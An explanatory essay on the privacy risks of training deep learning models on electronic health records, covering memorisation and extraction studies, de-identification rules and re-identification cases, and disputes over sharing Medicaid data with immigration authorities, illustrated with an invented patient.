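# Privacy Risks of Deep Learning on Health Records and the Ethics of Training on Crowd-Sourced Medical Data

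## Health records and the models trained on them

Deep learning builds software from examples. A training program adjusts the numbers, called parameters, in a very large network until the network's output fits the examples. Hospitals, universities and software companies now do this with patient records, because a network trained on millions of them can estimate which patients will need a long stay, which will return within a month and which insurance claims will be denied. The privacy risk is that the parameters can also retain details of particular patients (researchers call this memorisation), and that someone with no right to those details can then extract them. The ethical dispute is over whose data may be used for training and who must consent.

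Crowd-sourced medical data is health data that comes from many members of the public, outside their medical records. Some people provide it deliberately, for example as volunteers in a study, and others reveal it incidentally in what they post online or type into an app or chatbot.

### What a record holds

An electronic health record is the digital file that a care provider keeps on a patient. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects information in the record that can be linked to an identifiable person, known legally as protected health information.

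The file has two parts that look nothing alike: coded entries and free-text notes. Take an invented patient, Anna Keller, who is 47, drives a school bus and lives in the equally invented town of Harlow Falls. On 12 March 2025 she sees her family doctor. The coded part of her record gains these entries:

| Entry | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes |
| Diagnosis | Z21 | HIV infection without symptoms |
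| Diagnosis | F33.1 | Recurrent depression, moderate |
| Lab result | 4548-4 | Haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar), 8.4% |
| Drug | A10BA02 | Metformin, for diabetes |
| Drug | J05AR20 | Combination tablet for HIV |
| Drug | N06AB06 | Sertraline, for depression |
| Billing | 99214 | Office visit, established patient |

The diagnosis codes belong to a system called ICD-10-CM, the lab code to LOINC, the drug codes to ATC and the billing code to CPT. Her doctor also writes a note:

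> Anna Keller, born 4 June 1977. Seen 12 March 2025, Dr Osei, Harlow Falls Family Practice.
> Chief complaint: diabetes follow-up.
> History of present illness: 47 y/o woman, drives the school bus. Skips evening metformin on late shifts. Low mood since her son's arrest in January, sleeps 4 hours. HIV stable, takes her tablet daily. Employer does not know. Call mobile only, not the depot.
> Exam: lungs clear, heart regular, no foot ulcers.
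> Plan: move metformin to mornings, sertraline up to 100 mg, back in 6 weeks.

Both versions contain the HIV infection, but only the note contains the son, the arrest and the secret Anna is keeping from her employer. The note also contains a good deal of text that isn't specific to her, such as "lungs clear, heart regular", which appears in many other people's notes. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians also copy text from the last note into the next one. This matters for privacy because the line about the arrest may appear in Anna's file five times by the end of the year.

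A hospital stay produces a lot of data. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the records of a Boston hospital. Staff there scan a barcode on the patient's wristband when they give each dose of a drug, and bedside systems log fluids and vital signs. Professional coders later read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses to one stay for billing.

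### How a model learns from a record

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To train it on Anna's note, the program supplies the text up to some point, say "Skips evening", and the network assigns probabilities to thousands of possible next tokens. The program then computes an error from the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, "metformin". The error is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.5 if the network gave "metformin" a probability of 0.60 and about 3.0 if it gave 0.05. Finally, the program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error and moves the parameter a tiny step that way. It repeats this process for billions of tokens.

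For a text of tokens c₁ to cₙ and a set of parameters θ, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁ ; θ)

added up over all the texts. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answers. But the formula also has no term that separates medicine from gossip. The same small steps that raise the probability of "metformin" after "type 2 diabetes" raise the probability of "son's arrest" after "Anna Keller".

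A model can learn from the coded part in the same way, with medical events in place of words. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the record-software company Epic turns a chart into a sequence for its model Comet, now called Curiosity. The sequence opens with sex, race and a five-year age band. Each visit then adds its type, diagnoses, lab tests, drugs and billed procedures, and special tokens mark the time in between. Anna's exact blood sugar result would be replaced by one of ten bands. The vocabulary has 7,105 tokens, none of which could represent the arrest. To make a forecast, the model generates many possible futures for a patient, and the software counts how many include, for instance, a stroke.

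### Pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers run this loop at different stages. Pretraining starts with random parameters and uses a huge body of data. Continued pretraining starts with a finished general model and trains it on a large body of specialised text with the same next-token exercise. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Me-LLaMA, whose developers further trained Meta's general model LLaMA 2 on 129 billion tokens of medical text, including hospital notes.

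Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples that come with answers. Anna's note could be used for pretraining on its own, but for fine-tuning it would be paired with a question, such as "Will this patient enter hospital within 30 days?", and the true answer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to name diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Developers can train on patients' records at any of these stages, so a model pretrained only on public text may still have been trained on patients' records later.

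### What health systems build

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of language models that NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, pretrained from scratch. The pretraining data combined 180 million notes about 11.7 million patients, written between 2003 and 2023, with a larger amount of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on five administrative questions: whether a patient will return within 30 days, whether the patient will die in hospital, how long the stay will last, how much chronic illness the patient has, and whether the insurer will refuse to pay. Training the version with a billion parameters took about 30 days on 64 chips and would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices, which many large hospital groups could afford.

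Epic's Curiosity draws on more patients but a narrower range of content. Waxler and colleagues selected 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems, and left out free-text notes. On 78 forecasting tasks, the model generally matched or beat the team's single-task models, though it fell short on complications of high cholesterol. Twenty healthcare organisations were checking it against their own needs in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

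### Two scores and how to read them

Studies of these models, including studies of leaks, mostly report their results as two numbers. One is AUROC, which measures how well a score separates people with a condition from people without it. Suppose a model gives two patients with HIV scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has HIV with each who does not gives six pairs. The patient with HIV has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

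In these terms, the gain from training on patients' notes is large. After the same fine-tuning, the billion-parameter Lang1 averaged 0.85 over its five tasks, and a general model of similar size averaged 0.72. A model with further training on published biomedical text also did worse than Lang1, and the gap was widest when few labelled examples were available. Lang1's builders ran the comparison themselves, mostly on data from their own patients, but it explains why hospitals want to use the notes instead of relying on published text.

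Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a model flags 90% of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Among 1,000 people, if half have the condition, it flags 450 rightly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its flags are correct. If only 20 have it, the model flags 18 rightly and 98 wrongly, so only 16% are correct. The model and its AUROC are the same in both groups. Researchers studying leaks often build test groups in which about half the people have the sensitive diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues did so for good statistical reasons, but a positive predictive value from such a group will be much higher than it would be among patients of an ordinary clinic.

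A modest AUROC can also mislead, because it summarizes performance across all patients and can hide a high risk to a few. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first 50 codes of each patient's record, excluding any directly related to substance abuse, and checked whether the futures it generated included that diagnosis. The AUROC was 0.75. Under a strict cut-off, the model flagged only 162 people and missed 92% of those with the diagnosis, but 58% of its flags were correct in a population where about 7% had it. Neither the AUROC nor the share of correct flags can settle whether such a flag is a leak or just sound medical inference.

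### Three ways for Anna's data to get out

News reports and policy debates often run together three events that have different causes and different remedies.

In the first case, a thief breaks into the clinic's server and copies the database, including Anna's file exactly as the clinic stored it. No model is involved. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) rates breaches at hospitals, insurers and record companies as a greater risk than breaches of shared research datasets.

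Anna's data can also reach a company without a break-in, when her clinic sends the note to an outside firm whose software summarises it or when Anna pastes her own lab results into a chatbot. What happens to the data then depends on the contract, the law and the firm's conduct. Jiang and colleagues count it as an advantage of Lang1 that notes never leave the hospital's own systems. This prevents disclosure to a company, but it doesn't limit what the model retains, and the team trained it on the text of the notes "as-is".

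The last event, in which a trained model reveals a patient's private information, is specific to machine learning. Someone enters Anna's name, her date of birth, the date of her last visit, her doctor's name and the clinic's location, all of which an appointment reminder might show, and the model writes a note that mentions HIV. Ronaghi and colleagues ran this test on a model trained on real patients' notes and could recover a diagnosis of HIV with an AUROC of 0.82 and an abortion with 0.91. When they supplied only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the results were no better than chance. The person prompting the model needs no access to the database, and deleting Anna's file from it afterwards does not change the model's parameters.

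A medical chatbot that reveals a patient's data has not necessarily memorised it. Many chatbots look up records while they answer, and a fault in the surrounding software can show one patient's data to another. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, judge that leaks in working healthcare systems come more from such faults than from the model itself. This section covers disclosure to companies and leakage from trained models, not the theft of databases, which is an older problem with its own literature.

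### MIMIC, the dataset behind most tests

To find out whether a model reproduces its training records, a tester needs those records for comparison, and hospitals cannot hand them out. NYU Langone, for example, cannot publish the notes used to train Lang1. Epic (2026) maintains that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information, but outsiders cannot check this because the company opens Cosmos, and the tools built on it, only to health systems that contribute records. Some developers also withhold the model itself. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) cites a group that trained very large models on notes from the University of Florida's health system and did not release them, probably for fear that the models would reveal patients' details.

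The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its fourth edition, MIMIC-IV, covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit from 2008 on. Version 3.1 holds roughly 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a paper on a tool for querying the database. The curators removed names and other identifiers and shifted the dates, and the hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for patient consent. Any researcher may use the data after taking a course on research with human participants and signing a promise not to re-identify anyone. In the first version of the Lang1 paper, in November 2025, Jiang and colleagues wrote that privacy concerns confine the vast majority of clinical language models to MIMIC and PubMed, the public index of medical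 papers. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose the model for their tests partly because its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, so they knew exactly which patients' records it had learned from.

MIMIC is convenient, but it comes from a single hospital, and its notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports, not the years of repetitive family-practice notes in Anna's file. Its names were removed before any model trained on it, so no test on MIMIC can show a model connecting a real name to a diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues could test for that only because they had 378,035 notes from 192 small practices with the identities still in them.

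## Why leaked medical information does special harm

The law protects health records more strictly than most personal data, and people usually defend this on four grounds. A diagnosis can stay with a patient for life, others can use it to hurt the patient, and it can reveal something about relatives. Patients also have to disclose medical information to get treated, so fear of exposure can keep them from getting good care. Each claim is partly right, but some have much better evidence than others.

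### A diagnosis can't be reissued

If a thief copies Anna Keller's card number, her bank cancels the card and sends a new one, but she has no such remedy if her HIV diagnosis gets out. The harm depends on whether the leaked fact will still affect how people treat her years later, as HIV, a history of depression or an abortion might. Her date of birth is permanent too, but it is unlikely to have that effect, and her blood sugar result will be out of date within months. According to MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Tonekaboni and colleagues similarly regard a leaked age as fairly benign compared with a leaked HIV diagnosis or a record of alcohol abuse.

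### Who can use it against a patient

In 1994 a woman in Maine wrote on a dentist's registration form that she had HIV. The dentist refused to fill her cavity in his office and offered to do it at a hospital, where she would have had to pay for the use of the facilities. She sued, and in *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998) the US Supreme Court held that her infection counted as a disability under federal anti-discrimination law. She had disclosed her infection herself, but a leak can expose the same kind of information. In 2017 the insurer Aetna sent letters about HIV drugs to about 12,000 customers in envelopes whose clear windows showed the subject. Aetna agreed to pay about $17 million to settle the lawsuit that followed.

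There is less evidence about jobs and insurance. US law generally forbids employers from firing Anna over her HIV if she can do the job, and forbids health insurers from charging her more for it, though life insurers can still consider it. It is hard to find out how often employers break the rule, because those who reject someone over a diagnosis have good reason to give a different explanation. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of earlier research, describes patients who worry that recorded information could affect their insurance or future employment, but their worry doesn't show how often this happens.

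*Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Pregnancy Justice, found 412 pregnancy-related prosecutions in the two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in its June 2022 *Dobbs* decision. In 264 of them, information supporting the charges was obtained or disclosed in a medical setting. Of the 412 cases, 399 involved allegations of substance use during pregnancy and only nine involved abortion. Most states cannot charge a pregnant woman with an abortion crime, as The Nation (2025) notes, so prosecutors turn to laws on child abuse and neglect. Pregnancy Justice considers its total an undercount because no central database of such cases exists.

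An abortion case in Georgia shows how information can leave a hospital. Police charged a woman with murder, alleging that she had taken pills to end a pregnancy that her medical records put at 22 to 24 weeks, according to KFF Health News' *Georgia Woman, Suspected Of Taking Abortion Pill, Is Charged With Murder* (2026). At a hearing, the judge expressed concerns about the charge, according to ABA Journal's *Woman faces murder charge after allegedly taking abortion medication*. News From The States found that the police report cites a hospital security guard and no medical staff. The guard was a retired sheriff's deputy, and de-identifying the hospital's records would not have stopped him from talking to the police.

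A leaked record can also endanger a patient at home, for instance if a violent partner learns from it that she told a doctor about him. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found that a relatively high percentage of people in potentially life-threatening situations had not told a clinician. The study measured nondisclosure, so it doesn't show how often exposure leads to violence.

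### What a record says about relatives

Anna's note mentions her son's arrest, which is his private business and is unrelated to her diabetes. Nobody asked him before Dr Osei recorded it. The review of personal health records found that patients prefer not to share identifying details such as relatives' names and ages.

A leaked diagnosis of an inherited disease can expose the patient's relatives too. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a one-in-two chance of developing it, so a leak of the parent's diagnosis also reveals the children's risk. *Trust and Privacy Concerns Among Cancer Survivors*, a survey of women who had had ovarian cancer, assumes rather than finds that survivors may see sharing such a diagnosis as a breach of their blood relatives' privacy as well as their own. A diagnosis reveals a lot about relatives' risk only for a fairly short list of strongly inherited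 conditions. Most of what is in a record, including Anna's HIV, reveals little about an adult child's health.

### What patients keep from their doctors

A doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes HIV medication may prescribe a drug that interacts with it. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey of 4,510 American adults in two groups. In the younger group, 81% had at some point avoided telling a clinician something relevant, compared with 61% of people over 50. The survey asked about ordinary things, such as diet, exercise, missed doses and not understanding instructions.

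Respondents could tick several reasons for each thing they had withheld. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured (82% of the time in the younger group, 64% in the older). Privacy reasons were less common. About a third of the time, respondents ticked "I didn't want this information in my medical record", and about 13% of the time they ticked fear that the clinician would tell their family. Both groups were volunteers from online panels.

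Far fewer people report withholding information when the question is narrower. The US National Cancer Institute runs a national survey that asks whether people have ever kept something from a provider because they worried about the privacy or security of their medical record. In 2011-12, 12.3% of adults said they had, according to *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* (Ajayi, Olowolaju and colleagues, 2023) found that the share among women in the same survey fell from 13.4% in 2011 to 8.3% in 2018. American hospitals and clinics were moving to electronic records during those years, so the share should have risen if digital storage itself scared patients into withholding information.

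Patients were more likely to withhold information when they had a worse relationship with their provider. In the 2011-12 data, people who rated their care as fair or poor had a predicted 24% chance of having withheld something, compared with 8% for those who rated it excellent. Whether the provider used electronic records made no difference. Patients who trust their doctor will apparently share information without thinking much about how it is stored.

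This evidence predates the current uses of records, and the surveys didn't cover model training. In *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space*, a study of the EU's plan to open health records to researchers and companies, some interviewees predicted that patients would become less frank. In a survey for the publisher Wolters Kluwer, reported in *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026), patients were less willing to use health AI that needed their data, but people who decline these tools may still talk freely to their doctors.

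Clinicians hold back information too. In *Impact of Abortion Bans on Emergency Care for Patients With Vaginal Bleeding*, nearly all the emergency clinicians interviewed about Indiana's abortion law were unsure what they had to write down. One described colleagues who were afraid of putting something in a chart that could endanger the patient. If they leave it out, the next doctor who reads the chart won't see it.

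### The Medicaid dispute

The US government has come close to testing these fears since June 2025, when it began sending Medicaid patients' personal information to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, is run federally by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which had long assured patients on its website that it used their information only to run its health programmes. ICE had followed a policy since at least 2013 of not using the data to find people to deport. In July 2025 the two agencies signed an agreement that, according to the states that sued, gave ICE access to records on more than 78 million people.

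In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) temporarily stopped the sharing of the suing states' data. Judge Vince Chhabria faulted the agencies for dropping the old promise, which patients, doctors and states had relied on, without weighing the damage to Medicaid. He did not find the sharing itself unlawful, because several federal statutes appear to permit or even require it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the states had filed sworn statements from officials and care providers describing fear, people leaving the programme and less use of emergency and preventive care.

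The agencies then wrote down their reasons, and on 29 December the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a second order. It let ICE obtain the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. It barred ICE from obtaining any other data from the 22 states in the case, including health records and any data on citizens. Chhabria also read HIPAA's rules as allowing disclosure for this kind of law enforcement.

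CMS broke the limits within days. On 7 January 2026 it sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and a separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. ICE passed data on to Palantir, a software company whose app shows agents the addresses of people who may be deportable, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. CMS later sent ICE the January dataset again by mistake, and ICE deleted it. A day later a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not easily confirm it had found every version. Palantir says it has purged its copy.

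On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He left open what should happen to people with temporary protection from deportation and told both sides to work out an agreement. In New York, however, a federal judge refused to block a wider plan to share aid recipients' information, finding that the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm, as Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports.

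In the autumn of 2025, KFF (2025), a health policy research group, and *The New York Times* surveyed immigrants. About half (51%) were concerned that health providers would share patients' information with immigration authorities. Overall, 14% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries, and the figure was 48% among people who were probably undocumented. However, of those who had skipped or postponed care in the past year, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance and 19% cited immigration concerns. Those concerns are not only about data, since a patient may also stay at home for fear of meeting an immigration agent. Physicians for Human Rights found that 7% of the 691 health workers it surveyed had seen agents inside their own facilities.

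### Privacy as a rule about where information goes

ICE mostly wanted addresses, which are hardly secret. Anna's neighbours know hers. If privacy means keeping things hidden, it's hard to say what Medicaid patients lost.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this harm with a theory she calls contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Each social setting has its own norms about who may pass which information to whom, and on what terms. On her theory, a breach of privacy is a flow of information that violates the norms of the setting it came from. She describes a flow by the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms of the transfer (such as in confidence or under a court order). A change in any of these five can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

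Here is Anna's HIV status moving in three directions:

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Does it fit the norms of medical care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Dr Osei | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| A clinic employee | The bus depot | None that Anna accepted | No |
| The clinic | A model developer | For training, without asking Anna | People disagree |

Every row involves the same fact. Someone else learns that fact in both the first and second rows, so secrecy can't explain the difference between them.

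Nissenbaum treats a departure from established norms as a warning, but a new practice can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Whether the flow in the third row is justified therefore depends on the details. NYU Langone's Lang1 plausibly serves care when it forecasts which patients will return, but its forecasts of refused insurance claims serve the hospital's finances first. If the developer then releases the model and it reveals Anna's diagnosis, that creates a fourth flow, in which anyone who types the right prompt can receive the information and no terms apply.

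The theory is weak here because it relies on settled norms, and patients, hospitals and developers have not settled any for model training. It also doesn't measure how serious a breach is. For example, retaining Anna's diagnosis in a model that never reveals it arguably breaks a norm without harming anyone.

### How much harm there is evidence for

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that many patients have been harmed. There are few known re-identifications of patients, and researchers carried out many of them to show that it was possible. Researchers testing medical models also carried out the published extractions of patients' details. Thieves can more easily hack the systems that hold the records. MIT News reports that the US government recorded 747 breaches of health information over 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people, and that most were hacking or other computer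 incidents. In the same article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues, argues that there is very little risk if an attacker must already know a dozen dated lab results to extract anything, because someone with that much of the record has little need for the model.

The low count of reported re-identifications may understate the harm, because someone who identifies a patient in order to harm them has no reason to publish it, and the patient may never learn why an application was rejected. But this doesn't show that harm is common, since there may be no hidden cases.

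Many leaked details are also harmless. "Lungs clear" or a normal blood count would embarrass nobody. But I think the Medicaid addresses show that an ordinary detail can still do harm.

ICE asked for addresses, which are among the most ordinary details in a medical record. Whether a detail is harmless depends on who receives it, and a developer who releases a model can't know who that will be.

The sceptic's best point is that leaving data unused can also harm people. In 2005 David Graham and colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, to estimate that the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had probably led to between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Running that analysis a few years earlier would probably have spared some of those people. Whether such benefits justify using records without consent is a separate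 question. Graham's team needed access to the records but published only an estimate of risk, which reveals nothing about any one patient, so the benefit did not depend on giving outsiders a model that might have retained individual records.

The evidence shows that information from medical settings reaches police and immigration agents, that some patients withhold information because of their records, and that in 2025 many immigrants avoided care out of fear. The rate of harm from trained models is unknown, because nobody has counted the people harmed or knows how many were exposed. The surveys also rely on people's own accounts of their motives. A hospital could directly test whether patients withhold more when they know about model training by telling a random half of them that it trains models on their notes, then comparing what the two halves tell their doctors.

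## What removing identifiers does and does not achieve

Hospitals usually remove identifying details from patients' records before sharing them or letting a developer train a model on them. The resulting records may be de-identified, pseudonymised or anonymous. People often use these terms interchangeably, but the level of protection differs greatly, as three versions of Anna Keller's note show.

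### One note in three forms

To de-identify a record is to remove or alter the details that identify the patient. Under the commonest American method, Anna's note might become:

> PATIENT, born DATE 1977. Seen DATE 2025, Dr Osei, PLACE Family Practice. 47 y/o woman, drives the school bus. Low mood since her son's arrest in DATE, sleeps 4 hours. HIV stable, takes her tablet daily. Employer does not know.

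Pseudonymised data has codes or invented substitutes in place of the identifying details, so someone with extra information could restore the identity:

> Maria Dunn, born 18 June 1977. Seen 26 March 2025, Dr Hale, Corley Family Practice. 47 y/o woman, drives the school bus. Low mood since her son's arrest in January, sleeps 4 hours. HIV stable, takes her tablet daily. Employer does not know.

The clinic may keep a table that links Maria Dunn to Anna Keller. Even without the table, a neighbour who knows about the bus and the arrest could make the link.

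Data is anonymous when it can no longer reasonably be tied to a person. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) note in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* that many readers of European data protection law take this to mean complete and irreversible removal of anything that could even partly identify someone. On that reading, no version of the note that still tells Anna's story would be anonymous, though a count of patients in the state whose doctors moved their metformin to the morning probably would be.

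Anna's age, her job and her son's arrest are quasi-identifiers, details that don't identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination. Both altered notes still contain all three.

### HIPAA's two methods

HIPAA gives a clinic two ways to de-identify a record. Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier. The clinic must remove them whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, lists them:

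- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area
- every part of a date except the year, and any age over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device numbers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
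- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

Sex, diagnosis, insurance type and occupation are not on the list. (*De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (Stanford HAI, 2021) wrongly includes gender.) Dr Osei's name can also stay, because Osei is not Anna's relative, employer or housemate. The last item on the list can cover an occupation if only one person holds it. The US health department's example is "current President of State University", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. "Drives the school bus" could probably stay once the town is removed.

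Expert Determination replaces the checklist with a judgement. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. No uniform standard defines "very small", as the Network for Public Health Law (2020) points out, and some experts put a time limit on their certificates because risks change. The method suits a file that goes to a known research team. It is much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because an expert can't say who the anticipated recipient is or what that person already knows.

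Data that has passed either test falls outside most of HIPAA's restrictions, so a great deal depends on whether the tests work.

### The governor's hospital record

Safe Harbor's limits on dates and ZIP codes owe much to the re-identification of William Weld's hospital record. Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission had given researchers hospital data on state employees without names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list for Weld's home city of Cambridge, which included each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found the matching hospital record and sent it to his office.

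A linkage attack matches two datasets on the details they share. Sweeney calculated that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out 87% of Americans. In 2006, Philippe Golle put the figure at about 63%.

Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list alone did not identify Weld. The list had 54,805 names when Cambridge had roughly 99,000 residents, so a man missing from it could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. In his account, the match was certain because news coverage had already reported the hospital, the dates and the diagnosis.

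The general point is sound, but the 62% figure is too low. Sweeney could see the birthdays of the men on the list, so only unregistered men could have shared Weld's birthday without her knowing. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. That leaves about 61 men, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85%.

The case for Safe Harbor is stronger. It allows only a birth year and the first three digits of a ZIP code, and Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would now share those details with 7,299 other men. In a 2011 test for the US health department, a team tried to match about 15,000 de-identified hospital records against an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and confirmed two.

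Yet if news coverage was enough to identify Weld, anyone who knows when and why a person went to hospital may be able to find that person's record. Sweeney has said that the matching details need not be demographic, according to Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a study by Yoo, Thaler, Sweeney and colleagues, tested this with newspaper stories about accidents and other events that had put named people in hospital. In Maine's hospital data for 2010, 69 of 244 named people matched exactly one record. After the team reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, eight still did (3.2%). In Vermont, the number fell from 16 of 47 to five (10.6%).

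These samples are small and include only people whose accidents made the news, and a unique match isn't always correct. Still, the rates are far above the two in 15,000 from the 2011 test because the attacker starts with more information. A newspaper story gives about as much detail as an employer or neighbour might have. Safe Harbor therefore protects Anna fairly well from a stranger with a voter list, but much less well from someone at the bus depot.

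Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, concludes that the only protection after release is the recipient's promise not to re-identify anyone. Yoo and colleagues are sceptical of such promises, which can discourage researchers from reporting weaknesses without stopping a company that profits from linking records. Researchers must sign such a promise to download MIMIC, but people who use a publicly released model generally make none about the patients in its training data.

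### Predicting what the scrubber removed

Sweeney and the newspaper studies matched facts that were still in the records. A language model can also estimate facts that a scrubbing program has removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this at NYU Langone, the hospital group that built Lang1.

They argue that scrubbing a note removes the birth date and address but leaves text that is correlated with them. A patient's circumstances shape those identifiers as well as the illnesses and hobbies the doctor writes down. In their example, a scrubbed note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is a woman and probably lives in a wealthy area.

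The team collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients and removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used program. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, the year and the month of the note, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the insurance was public or private. They trained on 80% of the patients and kept 10% for the final test. The model beat chance on all six facts, even with only 1,000 training examples.

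It recovered sex with over 99.7% accuracy. That is less alarming than it sounds, since Safe Harbor lets a note keep "47 y/o woman". The borough results are more informative. Here are the AUROCs, multiplied by 100 so that chance is 50:

| What the model read | AUROC for the patient's borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Full note, with identifiers | 82.78 |

Removing identifiers lowered the model's performance by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from the medical and everyday content that the rules treat as safe. Some of the signal may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed. The hospital group has three sites, so a missed building name would be a strong clue to the borough. Knowing someone's borough is also far from identifying them, since most of New York's boroughs have more than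 a million residents.

To get from the six facts to a person, the team simulated a linkage attack. The attacker uses the predictions to filter a patient database, then picks one person at random from the group that remains. The chance of success is:

P(correct person) = P(patient is in the group) × 1 / (size of the group)

If the group includes the patient 34% of the time and has 100 people, the attacker's chance of picking out the patient is 0.34 × 0.01, or 0.34%. Keeping several likely values for each fact makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also makes it larger. Across all such settings tested, the highest risk was 0.34%. Always guessing the most common values gave a risk of at most 0.0091%, about 37 times lower.

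The model clearly helps the attacker, but a success rate of 0.34% means one correct name in about 294 attempts, and the attacker can't tell from the attack which name is correct.

The attack also assumes the attacker has a database of every patient, including each person's insurance type and the month of the hospital note. Voter lists don't contain those facts, and someone who has them for every patient has probably already broken into a hospital or an insurer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a partial database would make the attack harder.

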